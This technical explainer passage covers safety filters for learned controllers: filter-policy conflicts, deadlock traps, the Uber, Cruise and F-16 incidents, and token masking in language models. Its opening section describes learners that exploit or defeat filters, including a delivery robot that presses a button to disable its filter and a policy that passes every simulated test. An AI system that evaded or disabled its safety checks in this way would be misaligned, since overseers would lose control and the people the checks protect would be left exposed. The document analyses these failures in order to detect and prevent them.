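A policy can also learn to exploit a filter's mistakes. Langlois and Everitt mention an earlier experiment in which a learner defeated a learned action filter.

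### Telling useful adaptation from evasion

Developers who penalise corrections are directly training the policy to trigger fewer interventions. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Receding-Horizon Safety Critic and Differentiable Action Shields* (2026) gives another reason for the penalty: its filter's approximations become less accurate for large corrections.

However, a low intervention rate does not show that a policy is good. *The Geometry of Learning to Avoid Interventions* (Pronovost, Khetarpal and Srinivasa, 2026) describes a simulated lander whose supervisor stops it from descending too fast near the ground. A learner trained only to avoid interventions kept the lander away from the ground altogether. Many policies, including useless ones, can avoid interventions when the supervisor objects to just one bad action. Only the best policy could do so if the supervisor stepped in at every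 departure from it. Pronovost and colleagues therefore also penalise departures from an earlier policy that reflects some knowledge of the task, and their lander completes its landing.

If the filter overrides the policy less often, the policy may have learned to avoid the hazard, or it may have learned only to avoid triggering the filter. To tell which, engineers need to measure the hazard without relying on the filter. For the delivery robot, they could use a separate camera to count how often it goes through the doorway while someone is on the other side.

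| Route | Overrides per trip | Unsafe passages per trip | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short, with the filter on | 4 | 0 | 8 |
| Long | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| Button, then doorway | 0 | 0.8 | 5 |

The filter's log shows no overrides on either the long route or the button route. Only the camera shows that the button route is unsafe on four trips out of five. Engineers would also have to check real behavior in the simulated-supervisor task, because the policy trained by the evolution strategy passes every test in simulation.

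A penalty on overrides, however large, cannot solve the delivery robot's problem, because neither the button route nor the long route has any overrides to penalise. The robot still loses 5 steps' worth of reward on the button route and 6 on the long route. A penalty on unsafe passages works if it exceeds 1.25 steps' worth of reward per passage, because the long route then becomes the better choice for a learner that accounts for overrides.

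Engineers can also put the button out of the robot's reach, or add "filter disabled" to the failure set so that the filter treats pressing the button as unsafe and blocks it.

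## What goes wrong in machines when filter and policy disagree

Even when a policy cannot bypass its filter, the two can still work against each other. The machine may shake, stop short of its goal or drift into situations that were not in the policy's training data, without breaking a safety constraint.

### Oscillation

When a policy keeps repeating a rejected action, the machine can chatter between the policy's command and the filter's correction, as the car with the switching filter did. This makes the ride uncomfortable and can weaken the safety guarantee. Pizarro Bejarano, Brunke and Schoellig (2023), in *Multi-Step Model Predictive Safety Filters*, point out that a model and its error bounds may be wrong for rapid command changes if engineers did not allow for such changes when fitting the model. A filter that chatters can therefore push the machine into conditions that the filter's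 safety proof does not cover.

In one experiment, a small drone flew near the edge of its permitted region. With an ordinary predictive filter, its oscillations averaged 16.3 cm from peak to peak, partly because the filter minimised only the change to the next action. It therefore let the drone fly very close to the edge before making a large correction.

Their remedy is to count the corrections over the next M steps:

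minimise w₀‖π(s₀) − a₀‖² + w₁‖π(s₁) − a₁‖² + … + w_(M−1)‖π(s_(M−1)) − a_(M−1)‖²

Here π(s_j) is the action the policy is expected to propose j steps from now, a_j is the planned action, and the weights w can be smaller for later steps. With M = 10, the drone's oscillations fell to 3.6 cm.

When a car starts 12 m from a wall at 10 m/s and the policy always commands +1 m/s², a filter that minimizes only the next correction soon has to brake fully. Its squared corrections total about 727 over 25 steps of 0.1 seconds. Braking steadily at 4.2 m/s² from the start also stops the car at the wall, but the total is only about 642. A filter that minimizes the total over all 25 steps therefore brakes earlier and more gently.

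The safety constraints are unchanged, so the original guarantee still holds, but the filter has to predict what the policy will propose. Pizarro Bejarano and colleagues do this by simulating the uncorrected policy in the filter's model. This takes extra computation, and the predictions become less accurate once the corrections change the machine's path. A longer horizon also makes the filter intervene earlier, when the proposed action may still be safe.

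Engineers can instead penalise every rapid change of command, as one earlier filter for a miniature racing car did. But that also smooths out quick manoeuvres that are safe.

### A backup policy that stops too soon

If the backup policy only brakes, a robot can get stuck in front of an obstacle. The learned policy outputs a forward motion, the filter rejects it, and the backup policy keeps the robot where it is. The robot needs to go around the obstacle, but neither policy outputs that action.

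*Dynamic Model Predictive Shielding for Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Banerjee, Biswas and colleagues, 2024) measures the reward lost to such stops as recovery regret, the difference between the best total reward the robot could still earn from a state and the best it could earn after first taking the backup action there. Stopping on a clear road causes little regret if the robot can start again at once, but stopping where the policy will keep proposing the same action can prevent the robot from finishing its task.

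Their method keeps the usual backup-policy test. If the proposal fails, a planner searches for a sequence of n + 1 actions that maximises

r₀ + γr₁ + … + γ^(n−1) r_(n−1) + γⁿ Q(s_n, a_n)

where r is the reward at each step, γ discounts later rewards and Q is the learned policy's own estimate of the reward after the plan ends. Every state in the plan must be one from which the backup policy could still stop safely. If the planner finds no such plan, the backup policy takes over as before.

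Q lets a short plan account for things beyond its horizon. In one illustration, the robot can pass an obstacle equally well on either side, but a puddle beyond the horizon makes one side worse, so Q steers the plan to the other. If Q is wrong, the robot may take a poor route, but the test on each state still keeps it safe.

Across 13 benchmark tasks, the trained policy triggered the filter 76 percent less often than one trained with an ordinary backup policy, and earned 29 percent more reward. Part of this improvement comes from training, because the policy learns from the planner's detours and receives a penalty for each rejected proposal. The upper bound on regret shrinks exponentially as the planning horizon lengthens, but computing time grows exponentially. The safety proof assumes a model that predicts the next state exactly.

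### Deadlock at a round obstacle

A projection filter can stop a robot without using a backup policy. Suppose a robot on a flat floor can set its velocity directly. It starts 6 m to the right of its goal, which is at the origin, and an obstacle with a radius of 1 m is centred halfway between them. The policy always drives the robot straight towards the goal, at a speed in metres per second equal to the remaining distance in metres.

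With x for the robot's position and c for the obstacle's centre, a suitable barrier function is

h = ‖x − c‖² − 1

On the line through the obstacle and the goal, at a distance p from the goal, the barrier condition limits the robot's speed towards the obstacle to

α((p − 3)² − 1) / (2(p − 3))

The table shows the result for α = 1 per second.

| Distance from the goal | Speed the policy asks for | Speed the filter allows |
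|---|---|---|
| 6 m | 6 m/s | 1.33 m/s |
| 5 m | 5 m/s | 0.75 m/s |
| 4.5 m | 4.5 m/s | 0.42 m/s |
| 4.1 m | 4.1 m/s | 0.10 m/s |
| 4 m | 4 m/s | 0 |

The robot creeps up to the obstacle's edge and stays there, even though it could safely move sideways. The filter selects the safe velocity closest to the policy's command, which is 4 m/s straight at the obstacle. At the edge, standing still differs from that command by 4 m/s, while moving sideways at 1 m/s differs by √17, or about 4.1 m/s. The filter therefore outputs zero velocity, and the policy repeats the same command forever.

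Mestres, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters*, give an exact test for such stopping points, which they call undesired equilibria. For a robot that sets its own velocity, with the ordinary measure of distance between commands, x is an undesired equilibrium if

h(x) = 0 and π(x) = δ∇h(x) for some δ < 0

The robot is at the edge of the safe set, and the policy is driving it straight into the obstacle. At the 4 m point, the policy's velocity is (−4, 0) and the gradient of h is (2, 0), so δ is −2. On the goal side of the obstacle, 2 m from it, δ is +1. There the policy moves the robot away from the obstacle, so the filter doesn't interfere.

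The constant α does not appear in the test, so adjusting it cannot remove the stopping point, only change how quickly the robot reaches it. Choosing a different barrier function for the same obstacle doesn't remove the point either.

### Unstable and stable stopping points

Fortunately, the robot in this example gets stuck only if it approaches exactly along the line. Suppose it touches the obstacle at an angle θ from the line, measured at the obstacle's centre. The filter removes the part of the velocity that points into the obstacle, and the remaining part moves the robot around the edge at a rate of

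dθ/dt = 3 sin θ

The angle grows, so the robot slides away from the stopping point. Starting 1 degree off the line, it reaches the side of the obstacle in about 1.6 seconds. Sensor noise or an uneven floor would have the same effect. This kind of stopping point, called a saddle, attracts the robot along one line and repels it everywhere else, so a robot that starts at a random position has zero probability of ending there.

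A different policy can turn the same point into a trap. Suppose the robot has learned to keep close to a centre line and corrects sideways errors five times as strongly as it closes the distance to the goal. Its velocity is then (−x₁, −5x₂), where x₁ and x₂ are its coordinates, and it moves around the edge at a rate of

dθ/dt = sin θ (3 − 4 cos θ)

This is negative for angles between 0 and about 41 degrees. A robot that touches the obstacle within 41 degrees of the line on either side slides back to the line and stops. The stopping point is now stable, so a small push will not free the robot. Two saddles, one at 41 degrees on each side, separate the robots that get stuck from those that get past.

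Mestres and colleagues prove a counting rule for a single connected obstacle of finite size on a flat surface. If every stopping point is either stable or a saddle, there is always one more saddle than there are stable points, so the total is odd. Both policies fit this rule, since the first produces one saddle and the second produces two saddles and a stable point.

Some starting positions lead the robot around the left of the obstacle and others around the right. Because the filter's output changes continuously with position, some starting position between them must lead the robot neither way, so there is always at least one stopping point. The best possible result with this kind of filter is a single stopping point that is a saddle.

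The shape of an obstacle also matters, because a robot can get stuck in a dent. For one linear system and a hook-shaped obstacle, Mestres and colleagues found a stable stopping point with every linear controller that would otherwise reach the goal. A nonlinear controller might still avoid getting stuck.

They also found that a filtered system can obey its safety constraints and keep moving but never reach its goal, a failure that an engineer watching for a stationary robot would miss. In three dimensions, the system can circle a spherical obstacle forever. On a flat surface, a large enough α rules out such loops, but in their three-dimensional example no choice of α or barrier function does. Some filtered systems with fewer controls than state variables drift further and further from the goal.

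Several constraints together can create a trap even if none would alone. *A Unified Stability Analysis of Safety-Critical Control using Multiple Control Barrier Functions* (Reis, Carvalho and Aguiar, 2025) shows that stopping points can form where the edges of several unsafe regions meet and the constraints' corrections together cancel the policy's command. For example, if two walls form a V that opens towards the robot and the goal is behind the point of the V, the robot slides into the corner and stops. Pushing it along either wall does not help, because the policy drives it back into the corner.

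### Training the controller to avoid traps

Reis and colleagues list several earlier remedies. One transforms awkwardly shaped obstacles into spheres that move out of the robot's way in an imaginary space. Another rotates the function that measures progress towards the goal, so the robot no longer pushes straight against the obstacle. A learned method predicts how long the robot will be stuck and adjusts the barrier condition at run time.

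Chen, Mestres and colleagues (2026), in *Safe Policy Optimization via Control Barrier Function-based Safety Filters*, instead train the controller and parts of the filter together. The training adjusts the controller's gains, the constant α and the weights that define the "closest" action. In each round, the software simulates the filtered robot from 512 random starting positions and calculates the cost

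‖x(T)‖² + 0.1 ∫ ‖x(t)‖² dt

The first term is the squared distance from the goal at the end of the simulation, and the integral adds up the squared distance along the way. Both are large when a robot gets stuck at an obstacle, so training favours settings that free it.

The controller must also be able to reach the goal without a filter. The training method enforces this at every update, so engineers can stop training at any time and still have a controller that works when there are no obstacles. For the robot that corrects sideways errors too strongly, lowering the sideways gain from 5 to below 4 would turn the stable trap back into a saddle.

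Chen and colleagues tested the method on three flat layouts. In the first, which had a circular boundary, the initial controller had two stopping points, one of them stable, and the researchers observed none after training. In the second, which had one round obstacle, a stable stopping point disappeared after training. The robot's paths suggested that one unstable point remained, which is the best possible result. The third layout, a rectangular area with five elliptical obstacles, started with three stable stopping points and one unstable one. After training, all the remaining points were unstable, and every simulated path reached the goal.

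The method does not rule out a stable stopping point, because it rewards arrival from sampled positions and could miss a trap that captures only a small region. It also works only for linear systems with linear controllers, and all the tests used a robot that sets its own velocity in two dimensions. A neural network policy on a real robot would still need a check for lack of progress and a planner that can choose another route. A random sideways push is enough to free a robot from a saddle but not from a stable trap.

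### Pushing an imitation policy off its path

A correction can also work at first and cause trouble later. Many robot arms now use diffusion policies, which learn from human demonstrations. Such a policy starts with random numbers and refines them in several steps into a short sequence of movements like those demonstrated. It tends to work well in situations similar to those in the demonstrations and can behave erratically elsewhere.

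Suppose a person reaches across the table while a robot arm trained on demonstrations is carrying a block. A barrier-function filter pushes the arm sideways, away from the hand. The arm is now in a position that no demonstrator put it in, and its cameras show a view the policy wasn't trained on. The policy may be unable to resume the task, even after the person has left.

Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, avoid this by letting the filter change the arm's speed but not its path. Their method, published in November 2025, works as follows:

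1. The policy produces a sequence of movements, and the software turns them into one smooth path.
2. Up to 1,000 times a second, the filter calculates where the person could be in the near future, given limits on human speed and sensor error.
3. It checks whether the arm can move a little further along the path and then brake to a stop on the path before any dangerous contact.
4. If so, the arm continues. If not, it follows the last stopping manoeuvre that passed the check.

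The policy receives camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slow or stationary arm looks much like one in the demonstrations. The safety argument is the usual induction, where the backup policy is to stop along the path.

The researchers compared this method with a barrier-function filter on three simulated tasks. Both filters had to keep the moving arm from touching a ball that moved around on the tabletop. The table gives the share of 100 attempts in which the arm completed its task.

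| Task | No safety interventions | Barrier-function filter | Braking along the path |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lifting a block | 92% | 11% | 97% |
| Moving a can | 83% | 0% | 80% |
| Fitting a square nut on a peg | 34% | 0% | 30% |
| Average | 70% | 4% | 69% |

Römer and colleagues report that task success was up to 68 percent better with their method than with the reactive filter. That figure is the difference in percentage points between the barrier filter's 4 percent success rate and the 72 percent their method achieved when it allowed gentle contact. When neither method allowed contact, the difference was 65 points.

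The barrier filter almost never worked in simulation, so this comparison may exaggerate the advantage of braking along the path over a better-tuned reactive filter. The gap was smaller on a real arm that sorted blocks while a person took some from the same table. Braking along the path succeeded in 24 of 30 runs and the barrier filter in 13. In the recordings, the barrier filter often pushed the arm outside the region covered by the demonstrations, where the policy struggled to recover.

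Turning the whole sequence into one path also helped. When the filter handled each movement separately, average success in simulation was 28 points lower.

The policies succeeded about as often with the filter as without it across all the real tasks, which included taking a block from someone's hand and putting a fork into the mouth of a printed face. Without the filter, they broke a safety limit in every run.

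Braking along the path works well for obstacles that move away. If someone leaves a box on the path, the arm will stop and wait until the box is removed, which is another deadlock. Römer and colleagues leave planning around such objects to future work. The method also relies on a stationary arm being safe, even if a person bumps into it.

### The Uber crash in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's automated system was driving, and a safety operator sat behind the wheel. The timeline comes from *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the final report of the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB).

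| Seconds before impact | Speed | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44 mph | Radar detects the pedestrian, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 45 mph | The system changes this to an unknown object and predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | 45 mph | The classification switches several times between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | 45 mph | The system classifies her as a bicycle, still outside the car's path |
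| 1.5 | 44 mph | It detects an unknown object partly in the car's lane and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43 mph | It detects a bicycle fully in the car's path, and the steering plan is no longer possible. Suppression of braking begins |
| 0.2 | 41 mph | Suppression ends, an alarm sounds and the system plans a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39 mph | The operator takes the steering wheel |

Each time the classification changed, the software discarded the object's earlier positions, so it never detected that the same person had been walking steadily towards the car's lane. The design also did not account for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk.

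Uber's system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 m/s² or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s² per second. In an emergency, it suppressed braking for one second, or until the operator took over, while it checked the hazard and looked for another path. Uber told investigators that it added this delay because it was concerned about false alarms, which could make the car brake or swerve violently. The system did not warn the operator when the delay began.

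By this definition, the delay started only when the system's permitted braking was already too weak. If an obstacle stays in the lane, another second of driving makes the problem worse. After the delay, the system braked as hard as its limits allowed if that could prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alarm and slowed gently, even though harder braking would have reduced the force of the impact.

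By a rough estimate from the recorded speeds, the delay alone mattered less than the late recognition of the emergency and the limits on braking. When the delay began, the car was about 22 m from the point of impact. If it had started braking immediately within Uber's limits, it would have hit the pedestrian at about 35 mph instead of 39, because the braking needed 1.4 seconds to build up to full strength. Braking at 7 m/s² from the first instant would have cut the impact speed to about 18 mph. To stop completely within the limits, the car had to start braking about 2.2 seconds before impact, a full second before the system recognised the emergency.

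The car, a Volvo, had its own emergency braking system that could detect pedestrians, but it switched off automatically whenever Uber's system was driving. The two companies considered the systems incompatible because their radars used the same frequencies and could misread each other's signals, and because the brake module had no way to prioritize one braking command over another.

Volvo later simulated the crash with its braking system turned on, using 20 variations of how the pedestrian walked. The system warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and started braking 1.4 seconds before. The car avoided her in 17 variations, partly because slowing down gave her time to move clear, and hit her at less than 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed ideal sensors, so the real system might have done worse. The car was also travelling at about 43 to 44 mph when braking would have started,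 and the system was meant to handle pedestrians only at speeds up to 43 mph.

In this case, Volvo's braking could have acted as a separate safety filter, but it was off. Uber's suppression logic changed the system's output before it reached the brakes, but it did so by holding back braking. The case is therefore not an example of a safety filter wrongly overriding a learned policy.

The NTSB named the operator's failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She had been looking down, towards where she had placed her phone, for most of the last six seconds before the crash. The NTSB also blamed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and its failure to guard against operator complacency. Uber had relied on the operator as its main protection in an emergency, although it is hard to ensure that a person stays attentive on a route the fleet had already driven about 50,000 times.

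After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking systems available while its own system was driving. It also changed its software to keep an object's earlier positions after reclassifying it, and to brake as hard as its limits allowed even when it could not avoid a collision.

### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a driverless Cruise car in San Francisco did too much after stopping, whereas the car in Tempe had done too little. A human driver in another car hit a pedestrian and threw her into the Cruise car's path. The Cruise car braked but struck her and stopped. It then tried to pull over with the woman trapped underneath, and dragged her about 20 feet.

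Exponent, an engineering firm hired by Cruise's lawyers to investigate the technical causes, found that the car had mistaken the impact for a side collision. Moving out of traffic is sensible after a minor side collision, because a stationary car in the middle of the road can cause another crash. But with a person under the car, the only safe action was to stay still.

The pull-over manoeuvre was the system's planned response to a collision, and the system chose it after misjudging the situation. It resembles a backup policy more than a filter, because it did not replace a dangerous command from a learned driver. A backup policy is safe only in states where engineers have verified it, so a car that cannot detect whether someone is underneath it needs a different default. Cruise recalled the software on all 950 of its cars and changed the response so that they would remain stationary in such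 a case.

A standard test of the braking filter would probably have missed this fault, because the car had already stopped. Engineers also have to test what the car does after stopping, including when its sensors can no longer detect the person it hit.

### Ground-collision avoidance on the F-16

The automatic system that saved the unconscious F-16 pilot over Arizona also had to avoid false alarms. Fighter pilots often fly low and fast on purpose, and they would switch off a system that kept pulling the aircraft up, because it would be a nuisance in training and a danger in combat. The designers therefore ranked doing no harm first, staying out of the pilot's way second, and preventing collisions third.

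The system continually predicts the path the aircraft would follow if it rolled upright and pulled up hard, and compares this path with a digital terrain map. It takes over only when the predicted path comes too close to the ground. By then, an alert pilot who intended to pull up would normally have done so. The system returns control once the aircraft is clear, and the pilot can override it at any time.

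Like Uber's software, the F-16 system delays intervening to avoid false alarms. But its delay ends while the recovery manoeuvre can still succeed, whereas Uber's began after the permitted braking had become too weak to prevent the collision. The F-16 system can also use the full recovery manoeuvre without waiting for a person to confirm the danger. Under the same rule, Uber's car would have braked at the last moment when its brakes could still prevent the collision, if it had recognised the pedestrian by then.

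The Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) entered service on the F-16 in 2014, and its developers credit it with saving more than ten pilots. That record is good evidence that the system works when a pilot is unconscious or disoriented, but it doesn't show how often the system intervenes needlessly. Engineers would have to measure that separately, for example by replaying the flights in a simulator.

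The F-16 also has an easier problem than a car. Terrain doesn't move, and the aircraft carries a map of it. A car has to detect obstacles with sensors and predict where they will go, so a rule that waits until the last safe moment to intervene leaves little room for error in detection or prediction.

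## Forbidding tokens in a language model's output

A language model generates text one token at a time. Given the text so far, it assigns each token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. The vocabulary is a fixed list of tens of thousands of tokens or more. A decoding procedure then picks a token, either at random according to these probabilities or by taking the most likely one, and adds it to the text. This repeats until the procedure picks a special end token or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole text is the product of the probabilities of its tokens.

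The idea of a safe set carries over from robots to language models if the state is the text so far and the action is the next token. Suppose the output has to be valid JSON, a format that programs use to exchange data. An unfinished text, or prefix, is a safe state if some continuation would make it valid. The prefix `{"speed": 1` is safe because the model can still add a closing brace, but `{"speed": }` is unsafe because no continuation can make it valid.

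Text is easier to filter than driving in one respect, because the result of adding a token can always be predicted exactly, while wet roads or worn brakes can make a car respond differently than predicted.

### Masking illegal tokens

Constrained decoding applies to tokens the same masking that a shield applies to a robot's actions:

1. The language model computes a probability for every token.
2. A parser, a program that tracks where the text stands in the rules, lists the tokens that can legally come next.
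3. The software sets the probability of every other token to zero and divides the rest by their total, Z.
4. The decoding procedure picks a token, and the parser updates its state.

Suppose the first token of the model's answer would be "Sure" with probability 0.6, an opening brace with probability 0.3 and an opening square bracket with probability 0.1. If the answer must be a JSON object, only the brace is allowed, so its probability rises to 1.

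A finite automaton, the kind of state machine used in shield synthesis, can check simple patterns such as dates. A parser for JSON or a programming language must also keep track of which brackets are still open, because brackets can nest to any depth. Checking is harder because a language model's tokens rarely match the units in which the rules are written. In *Correctness-Guaranteed Code Generation via Constrained Decoding*, Li, Rahili and Zhao (2025) give the example of a single token made of an opening parenthesis and an opening brace, which belong to different parts of a program. The parser therefore has to check the characters inside each token.

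*Grammar-Constrained Decoding for Structured NLP Tasks without Finetuning* (2023) notes that masking works with any decoding procedure but needs access to the model's probabilities, which services such as OpenAI's did not provide at the time. OpenAI has since built masking into its service.

Diffusion language models fill in many positions at once, so masking each position separately does not guarantee a legal sequence. Dang and Ermon (2026) illustrate this in *Constrained Decoding for Diffusion Language Models via Efficient Inference over Finite Automata* with a two-character number. Both "1." and ".1" are legal, so a point is allowed in either position, but a model that samples the positions independently can output "..". Their method instead samples the whole sequence from the set of sequences that an automaton accepts. On a function-calling test, it raised one model's accuracy from 63.9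 to 71.5 percent when the model took the most likely tokens, and from 22.3 to 69.0 percent when it sampled at random.

### When the output is certain to be legal

The induction argument for robots also works for text if a program can check the rule and the mask allows a token only when the model can still complete the resulting prefix legally. The model then always has a legal next token, and any text it finishes is legal. A mask that checks only whether the text has already broken a rule can leave the model with no legal next token, just as a car that reacts 1 m from the wall can no longer avoid it.

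A length limit shrinks the safe set. If the limit is ten characters, a model that starts with six opening brackets cannot finish in time, because closing them takes at least six more characters, even though the grammar allows each opening bracket. The mask therefore has to track the remaining space and reject an opening bracket when too little would be left to close everything.

Without such a count, the model may never finish. Li and colleagues wrote a parser for a small programming language that controls events in a video game. They prove that every script their system completes will run without errors and stop, but they cannot prove that the system will complete every script. In their tests, every failure was a script that exceeded the 1,500-token limit, typically because the model had started repeating itself.

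In one case, the model apparently began to write a comment with two slashes. The mask accepted the first slash as a division sign but blocked the second, because the language has no comments. The model then extended the calculation line after line without ending it. Similarly, JSON permits any number of spaces between elements, so a model can output spaces forever while every prefix stays legal, just as a robot can circle an obstacle forever without touching it.

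Counting the remaining tokens would force these texts to end on time, but it would not make them useful.

### How masking distorts the model's choices

Masking can also change which legal texts the model tends to write. Park, Wang and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Grammar-Aligned Decoding* with five-digit binary strings in which an initial 0 may be followed only by more zeros. The 17 legal strings are 00000 and the 16 strings that start with 1.

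*The Parser Already Knows* (Özgü, Wu and colleagues, 2026) works through the case where the model assigns equal probability to both digits at every step. Each of the 32 possible strings then has probability 1/32. If we keep only the 17 legal strings and preserve their relative probabilities, each should have probability 1/17.

With masking, both digits are allowed at the first step, so the model picks 0 half the time. When it does, the mask forces four more zeros, and the output is 00000.

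| Output | Without a mask | Correct probability | With masking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 00000 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/2 |
| Each string starting with 1 | 1/32 | 1/17 | 1/32 |
| All illegal strings together | 15/32 | 0 | 0 |

In general, masking produces a legal text y of T tokens with probability

P(y) / (Z₁ × Z₂ × … × Z_T)

where P(y) is its probability without a mask and each Z is the total probability of the legal tokens at that step. For 00000, Z is 1 at the first step and 1/2 at the other four, so masking multiplies its probability by 16. For a string starting with 1, every Z is 1 and nothing changes. Masking therefore favours texts on which it has to block the model most often. The distortion also grows with length. With 20 digits, masking still produces the all-zero string half the time, although its correct probability is 1 in 524,289.

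The same effect occurs in a real model, Mixtral 8x7B. When asked for a binary string that ends in 1, it produced one about 90 percent of the time without a mask, but only 30 percent of the time when Park and colleagues applied the five-digit rule.

In program code, masking tokens can produce a legal command that does the wrong thing. Li, Li and Li (2025), in *AdapTrack*, asked a model to complete a line that calculates the rank of a matrix. The model's first choice, matrix_rank, had a probability of 57 percent, but the user's version of the software no longer included it. Its second choice, linalg.matrix_rank, had 19 percent and was correct. The mask allowed the model to start with "matrix" because other legal commands begin that way, then blocked "rank" once the model had written "matrix_". As a result, the probability of matrix_power, which performs a different calculation, rose from 0.2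 to 57.7 percent.

The size of the distortion depends on the rule and the model. *Future Validity is the Missing Statistic* (Nie, Meng and colleagues, 2026) measures it by total variation distance, which is 0 if two sets of probabilities agree and 1 if they have no outputs in common. For a model writing balanced brackets, the distance between the masked and correct probabilities was 0.996. This case is extreme because the unmasked model had only about a 1 in 10 million chance of producing a legal string. For sets of 3 to 24 legal JSON texts, the distance ranged from 0.17 to 0.68.

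### Correcting for what comes later

The missing information is the probability that the model would finish legally if nobody masked it. Call this h. The correct probability of the next token v after a prefix x is

p(v | x) × h(xv) / h(x)

where p is the model's own probability and xv is the prefix with v added. *Attention Meets Reachability* (2026) derives this from Bayes' rule. The numerator is the probability of choosing v and then finishing legally, and the denominator is the probability of finishing legally by any route.

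In the five-digit example, h is 1/16 after an initial 0, because the model would have to choose four more zeros unaided. It is 1 after an initial 1, and 17/32 before the first digit. The correct probability of starting with 0 is therefore (1/2 × 1/16) / (17/32) = 1/17. Masking treats 1/16 and 1 the same because it checks only whether h is above zero. Nie and colleagues prove that a mask gives the correct probabilities only if h is the same for every legal next token.

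h is hard to compute because it adds up the probabilities of every legal continuation. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, there are about 10⁴⁷ continuations that are ten tokens long. A parser can often group continuations that are equivalent under the rules, but they may have different probabilities under the language model. Nie and colleagues prove that, for general grammars with nesting, computing h exactly is at least as hard as counting the solutions of difficult combinatorial problems, even for a model that ignores context.

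Rejection sampling gives exactly the right probabilities without computing h. It generates whole texts without a mask, discarding each one until it gets a legal text. *Constrained Sampling for Language Models Should Be Easy* (2025) notes that engineers turned to constrained decoding because this method is inefficient. The average number of attempts is 1/h, which is about 2 for the five-digit strings and 10 million for the brackets. If each token has a 1 percent chance of breaking the rule, a text of 500 tokens needs about 150 attempts.

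Park and colleagues instead estimate h from earlier samples. Their method starts with ordinary masking and records how much probability the mask removes along each path. In the five-digit example with equal probabilities, once the method has produced 00000, it can compute that h after an initial 0 is 1/16, and all later samples have the correct probabilities. Real grammars have far more paths, so the estimates improve slowly.

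AdapTrack revises earlier tokens in the same text. When it finds that "rank" is illegal, it recalculates the probability of starting with "matrix", which falls from 60.46 to 0.55 percent. It then keeps "matrix" with probability 0.55/60.46, or about 0.9 percent, and otherwise tries another start. This improved accuracy over masking by up to 361 percent on a constructed test of choosing software commands, and by up to 39 percent on real code. The largest gains on two general programming benchmarks were 8 and 6 percent. The method corrects only for the illegal continuations it has found so far. A service that uses it should not show users text that the method may still withdraw.

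Özgü and colleagues estimate h with a small learned model that runs alongside the mask. For each grammar, they generate 1,000 texts without the mask and record which ones are legal. The small model learns to use the parser's state and the candidate token to predict whether the text will be legal. At run time, the software multiplies each legal token's probability by this prediction. Illegal tokens still have zero probability, so a wrong prediction cannot make the output illegal.

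In tests on 14 grammars for logical formulas, a simple version of the approach came closer than masking to the correct probabilities on 12 and took 2.5 seconds per text, compared with 3.0 for masking and 16.6 for Park and colleagues' method. It beat masking on three of four database queries and did worse on the fourth. The approach needs a model that already produces some legal texts. In the bracket example, 1,000 unmasked samples would almost certainly contain none, so the small model would have nothing to learn from.

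### Do constraints make answers worse?

Several researchers have found that models reason worse when they must answer in a fixed format. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) argues that small models are especially vulnerable because keeping to the format takes up more of their limited capacity. It also warns that an answer can be valid JSON and still be wrong.

In *The Format Tax*, Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) separated the effect of asking for a format from the effect of enforcing it by masking tokens. They gave six open-weight models problems in mathematics, science and logic, and asked for answers in JSON or one of three other formats. The request alone lowered accuracy by an average of 3.9 percentage points, and masking accounted for 1.6. Three of the four closed models they tested showed no average loss from the request.

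In one case, GPT-5.4 nano lost 59 points on the mathematics problems when a mask enforced XML output, but only 3 points when the prompt asked for XML. Under the mask, the model often skipped the calculation and filled the answer field with a phrase about solving the problem. Lee and colleagues suspect that its training in structured output had focused on JSON.

Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, prove that masking a final answer cannot lower accuracy if three things hold:

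- the prompt and the expected format are the same with and without the mask
- the model has already written the same reasoning
- the mask allows the correct answer

The proof uses the formula for the distortion. No Z can exceed 1, so dividing by the Zs cannot lower the probability of a legal answer. Both examples fit this result. None of the legal five-digit strings became less likely with masking, and in the matrix example the probability of the correct command rose from 19.2 to 20.1 percent. Masking did no harm compared with leaving the model alone, but it produced little of the improvement that a better correction could have achieved.

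In one of their experiments, models had to join the last letters of four names. One model correctly listed the letters o, y, a and a but then answered "oya". A mask that required exactly four letters changed this to "oyaa". This rule raised Llama 3 8B's accuracy from 53.6 to 71.0 percent, the largest such gain in the study, whereas enforcing only the JSON format had made no difference.

Some of the other gains depend on strict scoring. Enforcing the format raised another model's accuracy on this task from 23.1 to 86.7 percent when it reasoned inside JSON. But Nguyen and colleagues count an answer as wrong if the model wraps correct JSON in code-block markers or puts an explanation before it. Lee and colleagues try to extract the answer from such outputs, so the measured gain from masking is smaller in their tests. The stricter score is the right one when the output goes to a program that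 can read only the exact format, because that program would fail on these outputs.

The proof doesn't cover masks that restrict the reasoning itself. Nguyen and colleagues forced models to begin with "Let's think step by step". This generally helped but caused a 6.6 percent drop for one model on competition mathematics. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) found that switching on the mask before a model had finished reasoning could cut accuracy on school mathematics problems by over 30 percent.

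Both sides of the dispute agree that the prompt causes most of the loss, and their results support letting the model reason freely first, then applying the mask only to the final answer. When Lee and colleagues used a second pass to put a finished answer into the required format, accuracy improved significantly in 42 of 72 comparisons and worsened in 2, though the method uses about twice as many tokens.

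### Why a list of forbidden words is not enough

A mask can enforce any rule about the characters in a text. The simplest such rule for stopping a model from giving dangerous instructions is a list of forbidden words. This list blocks some harmless text, because short offensive words also occur inside ordinary ones (Melcer, Gonugondla and colleagues, 2024, *Approximately Aligned Decoding*), and it misses harmful text that uses other words.

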